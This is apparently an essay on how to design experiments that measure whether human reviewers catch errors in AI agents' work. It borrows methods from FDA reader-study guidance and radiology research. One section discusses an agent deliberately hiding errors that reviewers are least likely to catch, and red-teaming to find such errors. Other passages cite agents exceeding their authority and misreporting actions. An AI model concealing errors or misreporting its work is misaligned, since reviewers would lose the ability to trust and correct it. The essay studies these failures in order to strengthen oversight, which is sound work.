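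When a reviewer judges a case again after seeing a checker's output, the second judgement benefits from the extra time as well as from the output. Suppose a reviewer catches 20 of 40 planted errors at first and 26 after seeing the checker's warnings. The reviewer might have found some of the extra six on a second look without the warnings. Experimenters can measure this by asking for a second judgement on some cases without showing any warnings. If an unaided second look raises the count from 20 to 22, the warnings account for only about four of the six.

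Readers may also search less carefully during the first, unaided reading, as Freer and Ulissey's radiologists may have done. The FDA suggests randomly choosing some cases for unaided reading only, and revealing which ones only after the reader has committed to a first judgement. Readers then have a reason to take the first judgement seriously, since it may be their only one. The chosen cases should differ from reader to reader so that every case still gets an aided reading from someone.

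A sequential study can also understate automation bias, making a checker look safer than it will be for reviewers who begin with its warnings, as some radiologists apparently did with computer-aided detection. A reviewer who has already written down that a change looks wrong has a view to defend when the checker raises no warning, which a reviewer who sees the warnings first does not have.

The design works well for studying checkers, because the agent's change exists before the checker has looked at it. It is poorly suited to comparing doing a task with reviewing an agent's work, because an engineer who has just written her own solution can compare the agent's version with it, an advantage reviewers rarely have in practice.

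### Judging in separate sessions

The *crossover design* suits software whose output is available from the start. The experimenters randomly divide the cases into two halves. In the first session, a reader judges one half unaided and the other half with the software, then swaps the halves in a later session. Each session contains as much aided as unaided reading, so if readers are tired or inexperienced in one session, this affects both arms equally. But a reader may judge the same case differently on two days for no particular reason, which adds noise.

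Readers may also remember the cases. The FDA recommends a gap, or *washout*, of at least four weeks between sessions that repeat cases, and says a longer one may be advisable. It asks for data to support any other gap. Agarwal and colleagues used a minimum of two weeks in one part of their experiment. They added another part in which radiologists always judged unaided first, so that their results would not depend on the gap being long enough. They found no evidence that order affected diagnostic quality, but radiologists got faster as they became used to the interface. A study that measures review time therefore needs to balance the order of its arms even if accuracy seems stable.

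A study that balances the order of readings (*counterbalancing*) still needs a washout. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists read 50 X-rays twice, once with AI help and once without, over multiple days but with no formal washout. Each kind of reading was equally likely to come first. That stops memory from consistently favouring one arm, but a radiologist who remembers what the AI reported can use it in the later unaided reading. This carry-over makes the arms look more alike than they are, which could hide a real benefit or harm.

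Four weeks between readings may be too short for agent work. Chest X-rays look much alike, but an engineer who spent twenty minutes working out why an invoice ignored refunds will probably recognise it months later. She may also have told her colleagues about it. It is safer not to repeat long, distinctive cases.

### Showing each case only once

Experimenters can avoid showing a reviewer the same case twice by assigning a different reviewer to the case in each condition. Zheng and colleagues did this when they tested ClinGeX. In each of their three scenarios, 15 specialists shared 45 cases. Each specialist judged nine different cases, three alone, three with DeepSeek and three with ClinGeX. Each case went to three specialists, one per condition, so every condition covered the same 45 cases and each scenario produced 135 judgements.

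Three cases per condition are too few to show much about how a particular specialist benefited. The comparison works only for the group, and it loses some statistical precision because different people judged each case in different conditions. But nobody had to come back a month later or complete 45 difficult analyses, some of which took about an hour without help.

In the part of their experiment without repeated cases, Agarwal and colleagues relied on randomisation to balance cases across conditions. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* covers 107 radiologists from this part, who each judged 60 different cases, 15 in each of four conditions (with or without AI predictions, and with or without clinical history). The researchers chose each radiologist's cases, the condition for each case and the order of the conditions at random. Randomisation will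 spread hard cases fairly evenly across conditions with more than 100 readers, but may not with 12 or 15, so a small study should plan the balance, as Zheng's team did. The FDA suggests using a *Latin square*, a grid in which each condition appears once in every row and every column.

The same idea goes wrong if everyone gets the same division of cases. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists all read one set of 50 X-rays unaided and a different set of 50 with AI. The researchers split the 100 cases at random, but only once. If the AI set happened to contain easier cases, all 111 radiologists would have done better on it, and adding more radiologists would not have corrected the bias. Giving half the radiologists the opposite assignment would have removed the problem without any extra reading.

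### Comparing two ways of reviewing

Many organisations have already decided that a person will review the agent's work, and want to know how to present that work to the reviewer. In a study of this question, a person reviews the work in both arms and only the interface differs. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues explored it in three studies of 12 people each. In the first, everyone used the browser agent's existing interface, so the study could find problems with it but not compare fixes. The second compared the three summaries described earlier, using different tasks for each.

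Their third study fixed that. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with a copy of the old interface and four with a new one. The researchers balanced which tasks went with which interface and in what order. The new interface added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the log. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old interface (72.9%) and 37 of 48 with the new one (77.1%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

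One can work out the counts from the averages that the researchers published for each type of judgement. Half the answers were wrong, and participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the point estimate for the catch rate was 54% for both. The whole difference in accuracy came from two false alarms with the old interface and none with the new.

Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new interface, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, though the data are also consistent with no difference. Participants who passed a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but there were only 11 such judgements per interface and the confidence interval barely excludes zero. Even a possible increase is worrying, because a confident reviewer is less likely to ask someone else to look. It may have happened because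 the researchers based the checklist on the agent's own log, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick beside it.

This study can't show whether review was worth the time. Someone who accepted every answer would have been right half the time, but only because the experimenters had made half the answers wrong. The study also had no arm in which people did the tasks without an agent.

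### An allocation for 12 reviewers and 24 cases

Suppose we want to know whether a checker's warnings help engineers review a coding agent's changes. We have 12 reviewers and 24 recorded changes, 12 of them faulty. The two arms are review with warnings and review without them. Each reviewer can judge every change once.

Randomly divide the changes into four blocks, A to D, each with three faulty and three sound changes. There are six ways to choose two of the four blocks for the arm without warnings, and either arm can come first. Six times two makes 12, so each reviewer gets a different schedule:

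| Reviewer | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B, without warnings | C and D, with warnings |
| 2 | C and D, with warnings | A and B, without warnings |
| 3 | A and C, without warnings | B and D, with warnings |
| 4 | B and D, with warnings | A and C, without warnings |
| 5 | A and D, without warnings | B and C, with warnings |
| 6 | B and C, with warnings | A and D, without warnings |
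| 7 | B and C, without warnings | A and D, with warnings |
| 8 | A and D, with warnings | B and C, without warnings |
| 9 | B and D, without warnings | A and C, with warnings |
| 10 | A and C, with warnings | B and D, without warnings |
| 11 | C and D, without warnings | A and B, with warnings |
| 12 | A and B, with warnings | C and D, without warnings |

Six people judge each change with warnings and six without. In each arm, three of the six judge it in their first session and three in their second. Hard changes, fatigue and practice therefore affect both arms equally on average. The study yields 144 judgements per arm, 288 in total, and half of those in each arm (72) concern faulty changes. Researchers should assign people to the rows at random and give each person the changes within a session in a different random order.

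No reviewer sees the same change twice, so the sessions can be a day apart. At 20 minutes per change, each session takes four hours, which is already demanding. Two changes should not contain the same mistake, because finding it once would teach the reviewer to look for it again. Practice with the checker might also teach reviewers what to look for, which would improve their later work without warnings and make the checker seem less useful. A rough test for this is to compare the arms using only first sessions, before anyone switches.

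The same data provide two more of the five arms. Scoring the 24 changes as if everyone had approved them gives the result for the agent alone, once we adjust for how rare faulty changes are in real work. The six people who judged each change without warnings form 15 possible pairs, which we can use to estimate what a second engineer would catch if the two worked independently.

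## Planting agent errors in the case set

The allocation above needs 12 faulty changes, and the result depends heavily on which ones the experimenters choose. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the catch rate differed more between defects than between beginners and advanced programmers. Experimenters need a procedure for choosing errors because they could get almost any result, even unintentionally, by picking ones that are easy or hard to see.

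### Deciding which errors and tasks to represent

The procedure starts with a list of the errors that the agent makes. Bug reports, reverted changes and records of past incidents are obvious sources, but they contain only errors that somebody noticed. Published lists can fill some gaps. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) built one from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. They derived 17 categories by sorting 120 descriptions of failures by hand, then added six more by having a language model search larger samples for anything missing. The categories include exceeding the authority the user gave, misreporting actions, and using up time and money without making progress.

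Such a list helps with coverage but not with deciding how many errors of each kind to plant. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and concluded that neither Reddit posts nor unprompted memories give a reliable estimate of how often failures occur. Participants rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice, so a case set based on common complaints may leave out the errors that matter most. The study did not test what participants would actually notice. The list also excludes plain failures of ability, such as code that doesn't solve the problem, so a study of code review has to add them.

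The next step is to define the target population, the tasks to which the result should apply. For the company in the earlier example, this might be every change to its billing software in the past three months. The FDA accepts consecutive cases that meet written criteria, and an organisation with good logs can draw tasks at random. Picking interesting tasks by hand risks what the FDA calls *spectrum bias*, where the set lacks part of the normal range, such as changes that affect several files.

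### Three sources of errors

Experimenters can collect errors from real use, provoke the agent into making them, or insert them:

| Source | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | The agent really makes these errors | The known ones are mostly those that somebody caught |
| Running the agent on harder tasks or with less information | The error comes with a genuine record of the agent's actions | The yield is unpredictable, and the tasks may be unlike normal work |
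| Insertion by a person or a model | Experimenters know exactly what is wrong and where | The errors may not resemble the agent's own |

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* reports that the lead agent's corrections of its own errors made up 16% to 29% of all corrections. An error that an agent fixes before anyone reviews the work can't test the reviewer, so the set should include an error from real use only if it was still present when the person received the work. To find errors that reviewers missed, experimenters have to audit a random sample of accepted work. If 2% of accepted changes are faulty, they will need to check about 600 to find 12.

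It is quicker to provoke errors by choosing tasks on which the agent sometimes fails, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did with three tasks for a browser agent. The results were wrong in one of nine completed attempts at ordering a pizza, five of ten at listing a website's tuna appetiser recipes, and ten of twelve at pricing aquarium passes. In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had failed to scroll through the relevant section of the page, an error that someone inventing defects might never think of. Three other lists were incomplete but still reasonable, because the agent had found the recipes in a way the researchers hadn't anticipated. Experimenters who record runs in advance can decide whether such results count as errors, or drop the run, before any reviewer sees it.

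Researchers can also plant errors by withholding information from an agent. Taking the state file away from a coding agent would recreate the start of Grigorev's accident. In one of the X-ray experiments, the lead agent had a smaller context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once), and its software condensed its history 21 times instead of once or twice. The other agents corrected many of its statements about their programs and current state. Limiting an agent's memory is a fair way to produce such errors if the agent also runs short of memory in real use.

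Inserting errors gives the most control and suits large experiments. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports a 577-participant experiment that used a diagram-drawing task, chosen partly because a program could insert the errors.

However, inserted errors may be too easy to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about research done by AI, gives two reasons to expect this. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to human judges, so the remaining errors tend to be ones those judges overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't, and reviewers haven't learned to look for them. The argument is theoretical, but if it is right, a study that uses only errors people invented will overstate the catch rate.

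A sensible compromise is to find real agent errors through an audit and recreate them in other tasks, while keeping a few natural errors unchanged for comparison. If reviewers catch 70% of the recreated errors but only 30% of the natural ones, the recreated errors are a poor guide to how well reviewers will catch errors in real use.

### Sound versions and giveaways

Each faulty case needs a sound version of the same task. If all the errors were in long changes and all the sound changes were short, a reviewer could do well by flagging anything long. Dissanayake and colleagues avoided this by preparing correct, silently defective and visibly defective versions of every task and giving different versions to different people.

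The allocation for 24 changes could work the same way. Experimenters would prepare a faulty and a sound version of every change and recruit 24 reviewers, two for each schedule. The two reviewers on a schedule would see opposite versions of every change. Nobody would see both versions of a change, and every block would still contain three faulty and three sound changes.

Someone independent has to check that the sound versions contain no errors. If one contains an error the experimenters don't know about, a reviewer who finds it will appear to have raised a false alarm. The faulty versions also need to be checked for unplanned errors, which make it harder to tell whether a reviewer's report refers to the planted error.

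Editing also leaves traces. Suppose an experimenter makes the finished code ignore refunds, but the agent's record still shows it writing a line that subtracts them. A reviewer may notice the mismatch, which wouldn't exist if the agent had made the error itself. It is better to insert the error partway through the run and let the agent continue, so that the later steps and the final summary follow from it. An error that the agent then finds and fixes would probably seldom reach a reviewer in real use anyway. Odd formatting or a comment describing what the code used to do can also give an error away. The sound versions should get similar but harmless edits, so that signs of editing don't point to an error.

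To test whether planted errors are recognizable, experimenters can show people outside the study pairs of errors, one natural and one planted, and ask which one was planted. Someone who guesses will get at least 10 of 12 pairs right only about 2% of the time, so a score that high suggests that something is giving the planted errors away. Experimenters can also give a language model the same test with many more pairs.

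### Why errors must fall on realistic cases

Even well-disguised errors will give the wrong catch rate if they are in the wrong tasks. Suppose half of the agent's tasks are easy and half are hard:

| | Agent makes an error | Reviewer misses the error | Cases that end in an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Hard half | 18% | 35% | 6.3% |
| Average | 10% | 20% | 3.2% |

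Uncaught errors occur in 3.2% of cases, more than the 2% found by multiplying the averages (10% × 20%), because the agent makes most of its errors on the tasks where the reviewer is worst at catching them. The rate of uncaught errors equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance of the two rates, which measures how far they rise and fall together. In each half, the agent's error rate differs from its average by 8 percentage points and the reviewer's miss rate differs from its average by 15, in the same direction. The covariance is therefore 0.08 × 0.15 = 0.012, which accounts for the extra 1.2 percentage points.

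An experimenter who spreads planted errors evenly over all tasks will underestimate the share that reviewers miss in real use if the agent errs mostly on hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and reviewers miss 5% of the errors in easy tasks and 35% of those in hard tasks. They will miss 20% of the evenly spread errors. If 18 of every 20 errors in real use are in hard tasks, they will miss 32% of all errors there (0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 35%). The experimenter can either plant errors in that proportion or plant equal numbers in easy and hard tasks and weight the results afterwards. Both methods require an estimate of how often the agent errs on each kind of task, which has to come from an audit of its ordinary work.

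An agent might instead fail mostly on tasks where mistakes are obvious, such as a visibly broken page layout. Multiplying the averages would then overstate the danger.

### Enrichment and stress tests

If 2% of changes are faulty, a reviewer has to judge about 600 unselected changes to see 12 errors, which takes 200 hours at 20 minutes each. Enrichment, which raises the share of faulty changes in the case set, makes the study feasible. The FDA permits it, but advises manufacturers to weigh the amount of enrichment against the bias it introduces.

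Some of that bias is arithmetic. If a reviewer catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound work, 87.5% of her flags are correct when half the cases are faulty, but only 12.5% when 2% are faulty. Researchers therefore have to recalculate the share of correct flags for the error rate in real use.

A *stress test* is a reader study with a higher share of cases that people find difficult than they would normally meet. The cases must still belong to the target population. The FDA's example is a set with a larger share of small polyps, used to test software meant to find polyps of all sizes. Stress tests can need fewer cases, but they exaggerate the value of an aid that helps mainly with difficult ones. For a coding agent, a stress test might include more changes that affect several files than usual, but not puzzles the agent never receives in practice.

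The agency does not recommend enriching a study with cases chosen by how the device performed on them. A tool that checks agent work, for example, would seem very helpful if experimenters filled the set with errors it marks, and useless if they chose errors it misses. The advice can't apply in quite the same way to the agent whose work people review, because a case is faulty only if that agent failed. But experimenters can sample from the agent's errors without regard to how convincing they look.

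A study of how reviewers respond when the checker fails has to depart from this advice. If the checker marks 90% of errors, a representative set of 40 errors will contain only about four unmarked ones, too few to measure the catch rate reliably. Experimenters could instead choose 20 marked and 20 unmarked errors and report the catch rates separately. Suppose reviewers catch 85% of the marked errors and 30% of the unmarked ones. The plain average is 57.5%, but weighting the rates by how often each kind of error occurs in real use gives 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 30% = 79.5%. Alberdi and colleagues used a set with many software failures in a mammography experiment discussed later.

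Weighting can't correct for changes in how reviewers behave. Reviewers who see a checker miss half of all errors may stop trusting it and search unmarked work more carefully than they would in practice. The study would then understate the harm from automation bias.

The FDA also discourages reusing test cases after developers have retrained the software. If a manufacturer does reuse them, the agency recommends strictly controlling access, setting a small fixed limit on how often each case appears, and using new readers for every study. It also suggests retiring images from outdated equipment. Researchers studying agents have even more reason to be careful, because developers may train the next checker on published cases, and last year's agent may have made errors that the current one doesn't.

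### How the frequency of errors changes detection

Planting more errors may also change how people search. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search artificial images of luggage. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. This rise in the miss rate when targets are rare is called the *low-prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) reproduced it in a laboratory task based on mammograms.

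Gur and colleagues (2003) had seemed to find the opposite. Fourteen readers judged chest X-rays in sets with abnormalities in anywhere from 2% to 28% of the images, and the AUC did not change significantly.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that when targets are rare, people typically make fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits. This suggests that they demand more evidence before reporting a target and give up searching sooner. Demanding more evidence increases misses but leaves the AUC unchanged, as happened in VIPER. Giving up sooner should also lower the AUC, so Gur's result suggests that radiologists didn't search much less carefully when abnormalities were rare. However, his team tested a narrower range of prevalence that never went as low as 1%.

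Habit may also explain part of the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some circumstances people get so used to answering "absent" that they respond too quickly. That seems less likely when someone spends 20 minutes on each change.

How many abnormal cases readers expect can affect how they read, even when the images stay the same. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues gave 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, but led them to expect different numbers of abnormalities. The radiologists' eye movements differed significantly with what they expected, but their ROC results did not. In *Increasing prevalence expectation in thoracic radiology leads to overcall*, Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues used patients' clinical histories to make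 radiologists expect more disease, and the radiologists reported more disease that wasn't there. Experimenters should therefore avoid telling reviewers how many of the cases are faulty.

How often each kind of error appears also seems to matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognise, but the result is still another reason not to repeat one kind of error within a study unless the agent repeats it too.

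Most of these experiments involved searching images, and it is unclear how well their results apply to reading code. Researchers could find out by hiding the same 12 errors among 12 sound changes for one group of reviewers and among 48 for another. If the second group catches fewer, the catch rate in real use is probably lower still. Planting errors at a low rate in live queues would be a more realistic test, though in a breast-screening task inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

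### Six planted defects and how many people caught them

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. Before moving on from each of the six tasks, the 36 participants had to pass a set of automatic checks, and the researchers told them that these covered only basic functionality. In the visibly defective versions, the code typically returned nothing or an empty list, the checks failed, and a comment explained the problem. Participants readily identified these faults. The silent defects passed the checks:

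| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts: merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| Attendance: list who attended each class | Lists each member in only one class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Equipment: report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
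| Waitlist: put members in order of joining | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Tags: merge duplicate class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different after sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Billing: calculate each member's total | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

With so few people per defect, the individual rates are rough. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 38% for Conflicts and from 43% to 95% for Billing. Chance is still not a plausible explanation for the difference between those two. Because the rates differ this much, the overall rate of 39% depends on which defects were selected. With only the three hardest defects, it would have been 22%, and with only the three easiest, 57%.

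The researchers' pilot did not reveal this spread. It had six participants, so if it followed the main study's plan, only about two people tried each silent defect. With ten people per defect, the standard error would be at most 16 percentage points, small enough to distinguish errors that almost everyone catches from those that almost nobody does. But experimenters shouldn't remove an error just because few people catch it, because that would inflate the catch rate. They should use the pilot to find ambiguous instructions and giveaways, and to spread the hard errors evenly over the blocks.

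Participants reported high confidence in 79% of failures, so confidence was almost useless as a warning. They were slightly better at judging how thorough they had been, rating themselves 4.14 on average when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to the catch rate, and neither eye movements nor smartwatch readings reliably distinguished successes from failures.

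The researchers showed participants their results halfway through, after three tasks. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) before this and 18 of 35 (51%) afterwards. One participant, who had failed a task, recalled thinking that "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped. Equipment and Waitlist contain nearly the same mistake, one in each half of the experiment, so anyone who met both had an advantage on the second. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* describes a simple precaution, withholding results until the end. The 28% figure is probably the better guide to how unsuspecting reviewers perform, though even that comes from a study in which the agent's first attempt was faulty in four of every six tasks.

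The order of the tasks may have mattered too. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed those 11 attempts, so the difference is weak evidence that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time. The allocation above gives each reviewer a separate random order, which stops such effects from favouring particular errors.

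The experiment had no arm in which people wrote the functions without an agent, so it can't show that the agent caused the misses. The Conflicts defect is a "less than or equal to" where "less than" is correct, a mistake that programmers also make unaided. The experiment also can't show whether the agent made the final code better or worse, because the researchers decided how often the agent failed. The researchers could have another group write the same six functions by hand and test that code for the same defects. If most of that group also merged back-to-back classes, the low catch rate for Conflicts would be stronger evidence of the task's difficulty than of an effect of working with an agent.

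### Errors that an agent conceals on purpose

An average catch rate is useful when errors arise by accident, but an agent that hides errors on purpose could choose the ones that reviewers are worst at catching. If all six of Dissanayake and colleagues' defects served such an agent equally well, it would use the one in Conflicts, and the relevant catch rate would be 8% instead of 39%. Even 8% may be too high, because the researchers tried only six defects and others may be harder to catch.

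Estimating the worst case requires a *red team*, a group of people or models who write errors designed to get past reviewers, learn which ones succeed, and try to improve on them. Experimenters then have to test the most successful errors on new reviewers, because some will have succeeded by luck. If reviewers have a 40% chance of catching each of 20 errors, and ten people try each one, then more often than not at least one error will be caught by no more than one person. The catch rate among the new reviewers is only an upper limit on the worst-case catch rate, since a more capable agent might find a better way to hide an error.

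Ordinary agents may come close to this without intending to deceive, if *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is right that training favours errors that human judges overlook. So it is worth reporting the catch rate for each planted error alongside the average, even for an agent that nobody suspects of hiding anything.

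## Deciding what counts as a catch

Before reporting how many people caught an error, experimenters have to establish that the error is real and decide what a reviewer must do to get credit for catching it. Both can be difficult, because an edit meant as an error may turn out to be harmless, and a reviewer may reject faulty work over something that was fine.

### Establishing what is wrong with the work

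Experimenters can choose between four kinds of reference standard, or combine them:

| Reference standard | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|
| Known insertion | The edit does no harm, or the case also contains errors nobody planted |
| Executable test | Faulty work passes, or sound work fails |
| Independent experts | They disagree, or they overlook the same things as the reviewers |
| Later outcomes | The fault hasn't surfaced yet, or nobody has traced it to the work |

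Deliberately inserted errors are the most dependable basis for deciding what counts as a catch, as long as the original was sound. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer checked financial drafts that each had at most one wrong figure, such as one from an earlier period. In a sample of 30 companies, all twelve figures extracted for each company appeared on its printed statement, but a sample that small can't rule out mistakes in about one company in ten.

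Tests are easy to repeat but cover only what their author thought of. All the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study passed the supplied checks, so using those checks as the reference standard would have counted every silent defect as sound work. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines the same problem in code repaired by agents, where security holes can remain even when every test passes. A test can also fail sound work, for example, because it expects an error message to have one exact wording. For a planted error, experimenters should write a test aimed at that error and confirm that the faulty version fails it and the sound version passes.

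Some work needs expert judgement, and experts disagree. Two raters in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* classified 35 suspected failures as true, partly true or false. They agreed on 28, compared with about 16 expected by chance. In three of the seven disagreements, one rater called the failure true and the other false. The FDA advises that the experts who determine the correct answers should not also be readers in the study, and that manufacturers should explain how they combine conflicting opinions.

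Experts also need to know what the user wanted. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' aquarium task, ticket prices varied by day. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, another the maximum and the third the weekend price. In their comparison of three summaries, the researchers didn't decide to accept "insufficient information" as an answer until after the study had begun. It is safer for the panel to settle such questions from a written specification before the first reviewer starts, because changing the answer key during the study may bring it closer to the answers people gave.

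Later outcomes, such as incidents and reverted changes, miss faults that haven't caused a visible problem yet. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty. Reviewers stop 35 of them, and only 5 of the other 15 cause a visible problem within three months. Counting only those 5 as misses gives a catch rate of 88% (35/40), but the true rate is 70% (35/50). The audit of accepted work described earlier would correct this.

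### Carrying the uncertainty into the result

Random mistakes in the reference standard make good reviewers look worse than they are. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound work will have a measured catch rate of 64% if one in ten cases labelled faulty is actually sound (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 10%). Her measured false-alarm rate will rise to 16% if one in ten cases labelled sound is actually faulty. But if the experts overlook the same errors as the reviewers, the reviewers will look better than they are, and reanalysing the data won't reveal this.

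The FDA recommends confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty about the truth where appropriate. Researchers can start simply, by recalculating the result with the disputed cases labelled each way. Suppose a reviewer flags 14 of the 18 cases that the panel agrees are faulty, and one of the four on which it is split. Her catch rate could range from 67% (14/21) to 79% (15/19), depending on which of the four are really faulty. For a full analysis, researchers can repeat the calculation many times, drawing each disputed label at random in proportion to the panel's votes, and include the resulting spread in the interval.

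### Judging reports that match no planted error

Reviewers will report problems that nobody planted. Some will be real and others won't, so counting all or none of them can mislead. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), a study of a coding agent's work, acknowledges that its reviewers' findings were "counted but not validated as defects". *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of whether a rules file improves coding agents' work, shows how much validation can matter. Automated checkers raised 11, 6 and 14 findings in three arms of nearly equal size, and all 31 proved false on a blind reading. Fourteen were harmless comparisons of payment identifiers in files that also contained a decimal number. Without the blind reading, one arm would have seemed to have about half as many defects as the others.

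A study of human reviewers could handle unplanned reports like this:

1. Every reviewer states where the problem is, what is wrong and what harm it would do. Someone who won't judge the reports removes names, arms and mentions of a checker, and rewrites them in one plain format, since reports written with AI help can have a recognisable style.
2. The same person sets aside reports that match a planted error, then pools the rest from all arms, merges duplicates and shuffles them. Mixing in a few reports already known to be true or false tests the judges.
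3. Two experts judge each report separately from the same evidence, choosing "real", "not real" or "unsure". A third settles disagreements, and anything still unsure remains a disputed error.
4. The experimenters add each real error to the reference standard for that case and rescore everyone who judged the case, in every arm. A supposedly sound case that contains one now counts as faulty.

*SecondChance* (2026) used a similar procedure to check how agents recover from errors. Two of its authors read ten conversations from fixed packets, without seeing an AI's labels or each other's answers. They judged each action by what the agent knew at the time and could answer "Unsure". They agreed on all 60 answers, probably because many of the questions were factual, such as whether a field was back at its correct value.

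Nobody can count the unplanned errors that everyone missed, and the same is true of errors from real use. A study should therefore base its main result on the planted errors and report the unplanned ones separately.

### Rejecting the right case for the wrong reason

Suppose an agent's billing change ignores refunds but rounds amounts correctly, and three engineers review it:

| Reviewer | Response | Scored by case | Scored by error |
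|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Rejects it because refunds are missing | Hit | Hit |
| Ben | Rejects it because he thinks the rounding is wrong | Hit | Miss and one false report |
| Chloe | Passes it | Miss | Miss |

The catch rate is two in three by case and one in three by error. A study can report both rates, but which is better depends on what happens after a rejection. If Ben's comment goes back to the agent, the agent may change the rounding, which was correct, and leave the refunds out again. If an engineer rewrites rejected changes from scratch, Ben's mistake does little harm. Any reason for refusing "terraform destroy" would also have saved Grigorev's database, at least for the moment.

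Readers of mammograms often recall a woman who has cancer without having marked the cancer itself. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, re-examined the paper forms from a British experiment in which 50 readers had judged the same films with and without computer-aided detection. For the 45 less obvious cancers, they checked whether readers had marked the cancer as suspicious. Readers recalled the woman in 1,438 of 2,142 readings without the software and in 1,450 of 2,142 with it. In 196 of the recalls in each arm, about 13.5%, they had marked only something else. Counting only the recalls in which the reader marked the cancer lowers the catch rate from 67% to 58% without the software and from 68% to 59% with it. Alberdi's team cautions that a different rule for matching marks to cancers could have changed the 13.5% figure, and that only one expert had located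 the cancers.

The choice of unit can also affect whether a study finds an effect. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, readers first recalled cases without a limit, then had to aim for recall rates of 15% and 10%. The share of cancer cases they recalled changed significantly (p = 0.002), but the share of individual lesions they located did not (p = 0.371). Researchers who chose the unit after seeing these results could report either conclusion, which is why the FDA wants the scoring rule fixed in advance.

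That rule must define how close a reader's answer has to be to count. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a cancer counted as located if the reader marked a point within the lesion's radius and rated it at least 3 out of 5. Line numbers are a poor substitute for that radius in code. A reviewer can comment on the faulty line because she dislikes a variable name, or notice from an invoice that the refunds are missing without opening the file.

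Some errors have no location. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions, where he had deleted information. For agent work, it makes more sense to match reports to errors by content than by location. A report would count as a catch if it identifies the incorrect behaviour or gives an input that exposes it. "The totals look odd" would not count. Alberdi's team planned to record ambiguous marks separately so that they could run the analysis under either interpretation, and the same precaution would work for vague reports.

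### Free-response scoring

When a case can contain several errors, reviewers should be free to report as many problems as they find and rate their suspicion of each. A free-response ROC (FROC) curve plots the share of errors they locate against the number of false reports per case. Suppose ten pieces of agent work contain eight errors between them, and a reviewer rates each report from 1 to 3:

| Count reports rated | Errors located | False reports per case |
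|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4/8 = 50% | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| 2 or more | 5/8 = 63% | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| 1 or more | 6/8 = 75% | 10/10 = 1.0 |

*EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a study of CT scans, notes that the vertical axis stops at 100% but the horizontal axis has no upper limit, because a reader can make any number of false marks. This makes the area under the curve awkward to compare. The study's solution is the *alternative FROC* curve, which uses only the highest-rated false mark on each case, so the horizontal axis becomes the share of cases with a false mark at or above each rating. Someone who makes 20 trivial complaints about one piece of work then counts as having raised one false alarm. If no case has more than one error, researchers can instead use the *localisation ROC* curve, which *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* describes for tasks where observers must search for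 a lesion.

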